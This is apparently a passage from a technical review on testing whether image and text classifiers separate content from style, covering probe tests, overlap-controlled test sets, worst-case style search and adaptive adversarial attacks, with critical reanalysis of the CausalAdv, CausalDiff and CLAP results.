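A common test for leakage is to train a second model, called a probe, to predict style from the content code. The synthetic experiments with paired views showed that high probe accuracy is weak evidence of leakage when style and content are correlated. If 90% of hares are brown and 90% of teapots are white, a probe can predict colour with 90% accuracy from a code that contains only shape.

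One improvement is to run the probe on hares alone, giving brown and white hares equal total weight. If the code contains only the class, the probe can't score above 50%. A higher score is still ambiguous, because brown hares may have longer ears, and ear length is content.

Comparing a picture with a restyled copy avoids this ambiguity. If the two get different codes, the code depends on style, however strongly style and content are correlated in the data.

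Low probe scores can mislead as well. If $s$ is standard normal and one output of the code is $s^2$, a linear probe that predicts $s$ from that output has an $R^2$ of zero, even though the output depends only on style. A probe can also show only that style information is present, and it takes a change in the prediction to show that the classifier uses it.

### Varying how strongly the nuisance predicts the label

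When restyled pairs are scarce, a tester can build several test sets that differ in how well the nuisance predicts the label. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with English translations of the Bible. Its classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, had to identify which translation a passage came from, so style determines the label and content is the nuisance, the reverse of the usual setup.

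They controlled the overlap

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)},$$

where $C$ is the passage, $S$ is the translation, $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. At $\alpha = 0$ the translations cover entirely different passages, so a mention of Noah could give away the answer. At $\alpha = 1$ they cover the same passages, and the subject matter is useless. The table shows results for two translations, where guessing gives 50%.

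| Overlap in training | Accuracy on test data with the same overlap | Accuracy on test data with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

An ordinary test would rank these classifiers in almost exactly the wrong order. The one that scores 94.9% has learned little about the translations themselves.

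Liu, Du and colleagues also used a probe that avoids the correlation problem. They froze each classifier and trained linear maps to match its representations of the same passage in two translations. Every passage in the probe's data appeared in both translations, so knowing the translation did not help identify the passage. The probe identified the right passage more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap, and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap.

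The study covers one language model and one unusual text, but the design carries over to pictures. A tester could make three test sets of hares and teapots, in which colour matches shape 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. A classifier that ignores colour should score about the same on all three.

### Searching for the worst style

Random restyling measures only a classifier's average behaviour. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of all combinations of picture and style, and the errors are independent. An attacker who can try 50 styles on each picture will cause at least one error on $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of pictures.

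If there are only two or three style variables, the tester can try a fine grid of values. With more variables and a differentiable renderer, the tester can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to style. Without such a renderer, the tester can change the style in small steps and keep each change that lowers the score of the correct label. Either search can get stuck in a local optimum, so it should start from several styles.

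The tester should then score the classifier on each picture using the worst style for that picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the same advice for combining several attacks, which is to use the most damaging attack on each image rather than the one that does the most damage on average. If two lamp positions each fool the classifier on a different 10% of the pictures, its accuracy is 80%, not 90%.

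Proving that no damaging style exists requires checking every style or bounding how far style can move the code, because a failed search may have missed one.

### Small perturbations adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Even researchers who test their own defences this way often miss the weakness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

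Standard attacks are still a useful minimum. AutoAttack, for instance, includes two gradient attacks with different loss functions, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to this diversity, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that the attacks have converged. Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one defended network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

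An adaptive attacker of a content classifier would at least try to push the content code towards that of another class. If the system cleans the picture or estimates its style before classifying, the attack has to pass through those stages too. If any stage is random, the attacker should average the gradient over many random draws. The attack has not converged if doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy.

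The last step is to remove the separating component and keep everything else the same, including the data, the network and any adversarial training. Without this comparison, researchers may attribute robustness to the separation when another part of the system provides it.

### CausalAdv

In CausalAdv, Zhang and colleagues assume the causal graph and split the network's own representation in two. They treat the part that the final layer uses to predict the label as content, and the directions orthogonal to it as style. The method has no signal that identifies content, so if the network relies on colour to recognise hares, colour is counted as content.

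A second classifier then predicts the label from the style part, for both natural and perturbed pictures, and training reduces its errors on both. Without this loss term, the method becomes either the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues or TRADES, a variant that pulls the predictions on perturbed pictures towards those on natural ones. The published comparison with these methods therefore already tests the effect of removing the separating component. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attacks at the usual budget of 8/255.

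| Base method | Ordinary accuracy, smaller network (without → with the style term) | 20-step PGD, smaller network | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max training | 83.56% → 80.42% | 51.92% → 54.44% | 49.58% → 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% → 81.22% | 53.64% → 54.55% | 52.46% → 54.09% |

The style term adds 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other 50 or so come from adversarial training. Giving the term more weight doesn't help. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.5 to 2 in the TRADES version, accuracy under PGD fell to 52.07%, below that of plain TRADES.

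They also tried an adaptive attack that included their own training loss, which lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. But running the standard attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.05%. Twenty steps were therefore too few, and a longer adaptive attack might have lowered accuracy further.

Even the small gain probably does not come from ignoring style. The extra term trains the style part to predict the label, which adds label information to that part instead of removing it. The term may act as a second, robust classifier that shares the same network. A useful control would train the second classifier on arbitrary directions of the representation instead of the style part. The reported tests also use only norm-bounded attacks, which cannot show whether predictions change with style.

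*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later reported much lower scores under AutoAttack at the same budget: 24.36% for the version based on min-max training and 8.76% for the TRADES version. The min-max version's ordinary accuracy was also lower, at 70.22% compared with 85.24% in the original experiments on the larger network, so the copy tested may have been poorly trained. That can't explain the TRADES result, because its ordinary accuracy was close to the original, so the two sets of results remain in conflict.

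### CausalDiff

CausalDiff assumes a similar graph and uses the class label as its signal. An encoder produces a content code and a style code, and a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in small steps, learns to rebuild the original picture from both codes. Training also makes the content code predict the label and penalises statistical dependence between the two codes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier identifiability result for graphs of this kind but do not prove one for their method. Labels and independence alone do not identify content, as the twisted disc showed.

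Classifying a picture takes three stages. The system first purifies the picture, adjusting its pixels to make it more probable under the diffusion model. It then searches for the content and style codes that best rebuild the purified picture. Finally, it predicts the label from the content code. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when parts of the system are missing:

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
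|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.23% | 83.01% |
| Purification followed by a standard classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% |
| Search for the codes, without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% |
| The same, trained without the penalty on dependence | Below 91.21% | 65.04% |
| Content code straight from the encoder | 91.99% | 0.00% |

The last row matters most for a claim about content, because its encoder was trained with the full separation objective and its content code predicted the label very well, but it had no robustness. The robustness comes from purification and the search through the generative model. The penalty that separates the codes adds about 4 points, or 21 pictures in a test sample of 512.

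Separating content from style made more difference in a small simulation, where a model that did so kept at least 71.8% accuracy under a large perturbation, compared with 61.4% for a model that used a single code for both. The simulated data followed the assumed graph exactly, with linear mixing, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

The reliability of the 83.01% figure depends on the attacks used to measure it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack with gradients through the entire system, which is the right approach. They also ran an attack that approximates the gradients and averages them over 20 random draws, and the system scored 88.48%. That attack seems to be weak against purification, because DiffPure, an earlier purification defence, scored 81.40% under it but 53.12% under AutoAttack. None of the reported tests combines exact gradients with averaging, which is needed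 because the system's purification stage uses random noise.

Stronger attacks on purification already existed. *DiffAttack* (2023) targets the intermediate steps of the diffusion process, and it beat earlier adaptive attacks on such defences by a large margin. Until CausalDiff is tested against an attack of that type, 83% is best read as an upper limit. Testing is slow because the system needs about 5 seconds per picture, versus 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network.

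One experiment did change style, by adding artificial fog to images of German traffic signs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.85% to 86.13%, while the best of the other defences in the comparison scored 78.13% in fog. The drop means that the classifier does not ignore fog, unless the fog was thick enough to hide the signs.

### CLAP

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *CLAP*, use paired views, the signal with the clearest theory behind it, but make the pairs from text. They take a prompt such as "a realistic painting of a large red car" and delete the size or the colour, or change the word order. They keep CLIP's encoders fixed and train a small network on top of the text encoder with InfoNCE, so that the altered prompts get similar codes. They then attach the same network to the image encoder.

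The theorem on paired views does not cover this last step, because it requires every style variable to change and the prompts don't mention the lamp's position or the background. The image encoder must also represent style the same way the text encoder does. Cai, Liu and colleagues assume this because images and text share the same hidden variables.

The finished system also differs from the one they trained. The small network adds a correction to CLIP's code, with a weight of 1 during training. For classification, they reduce the weight to between 0.056 and 0.208, depending on the data set. A correction that removed a style completely in training would therefore remove at most about a fifth of it during classification.

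The experiments used zero-shot classification, which compares a picture's code with the codes of the class names and needs no labelled pictures. The attacks had a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while PGD and CW take 20 steps with different loss functions. The table gives averages over four data sets. The last column, calculated for this report, is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

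| Attack | CLIP | CLAP | Share of ordinary accuracy that remains (CLIP → CLAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 79.9% | |
| FGSM | 63.5% | 65.8% | 82% → 82% |
| PGD | 13.0% | 14.0% | 17% → 17% |
| CW | 11.0% | 12.1% | 14% → 15% |

CLAP's accuracy is 1.0 to 2.3 points higher under attack and 2.5 points higher without one. The share of its accuracy that it keeps under attack hardly changes, so the simplest explanation is that CLAP is a slightly better classifier, not a more robust one.

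CLAP's accuracy under PGD is low, at 30.8% on PACS, 3.2% on VLCS, 10.6% on OfficeHome and 11.2% on DomainNet. Most of the PACS figure comes from sketches, on which CLAP scores 79.2%, compared with 1.8% on paintings.

Stronger attacks would probably lower accuracy further. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), plain CLIP scored 0.0% on all eight data sets under 100 steps of PGD, at half of CLAP's perturbation budget. The data sets were different, but CLIP's 13.0% in the table suggests that 20 steps were too few.

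The evidence that CLAP ignores the style of prompts is better. Across three ways of phrasing the same class name, CLIP's accuracy varied by 2.7 points on average and CLAP's by 1.1. On VLCS, the variation was 6.1 points for CLIP and 0.8 for CLAP. This test changes style while holding content fixed, but only in the text. The four data sets can't provide the same test for images because, although they contain pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches, they don't show the same object in each style.

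CLAP's largest reported gain shows why a classifier needs to be tested with several attacks on each picture. When Cai, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one labelled picture per class, CLAP raised average accuracy by 11.7 points under PGD but by only 2.3 points under CW. On PACS, this classifier scored 73.4% under PGD and 27.0% under CW. An attacker can choose either attack, so the classifier's accuracy against an attacker with this perturbation budget is at most 27.0%.
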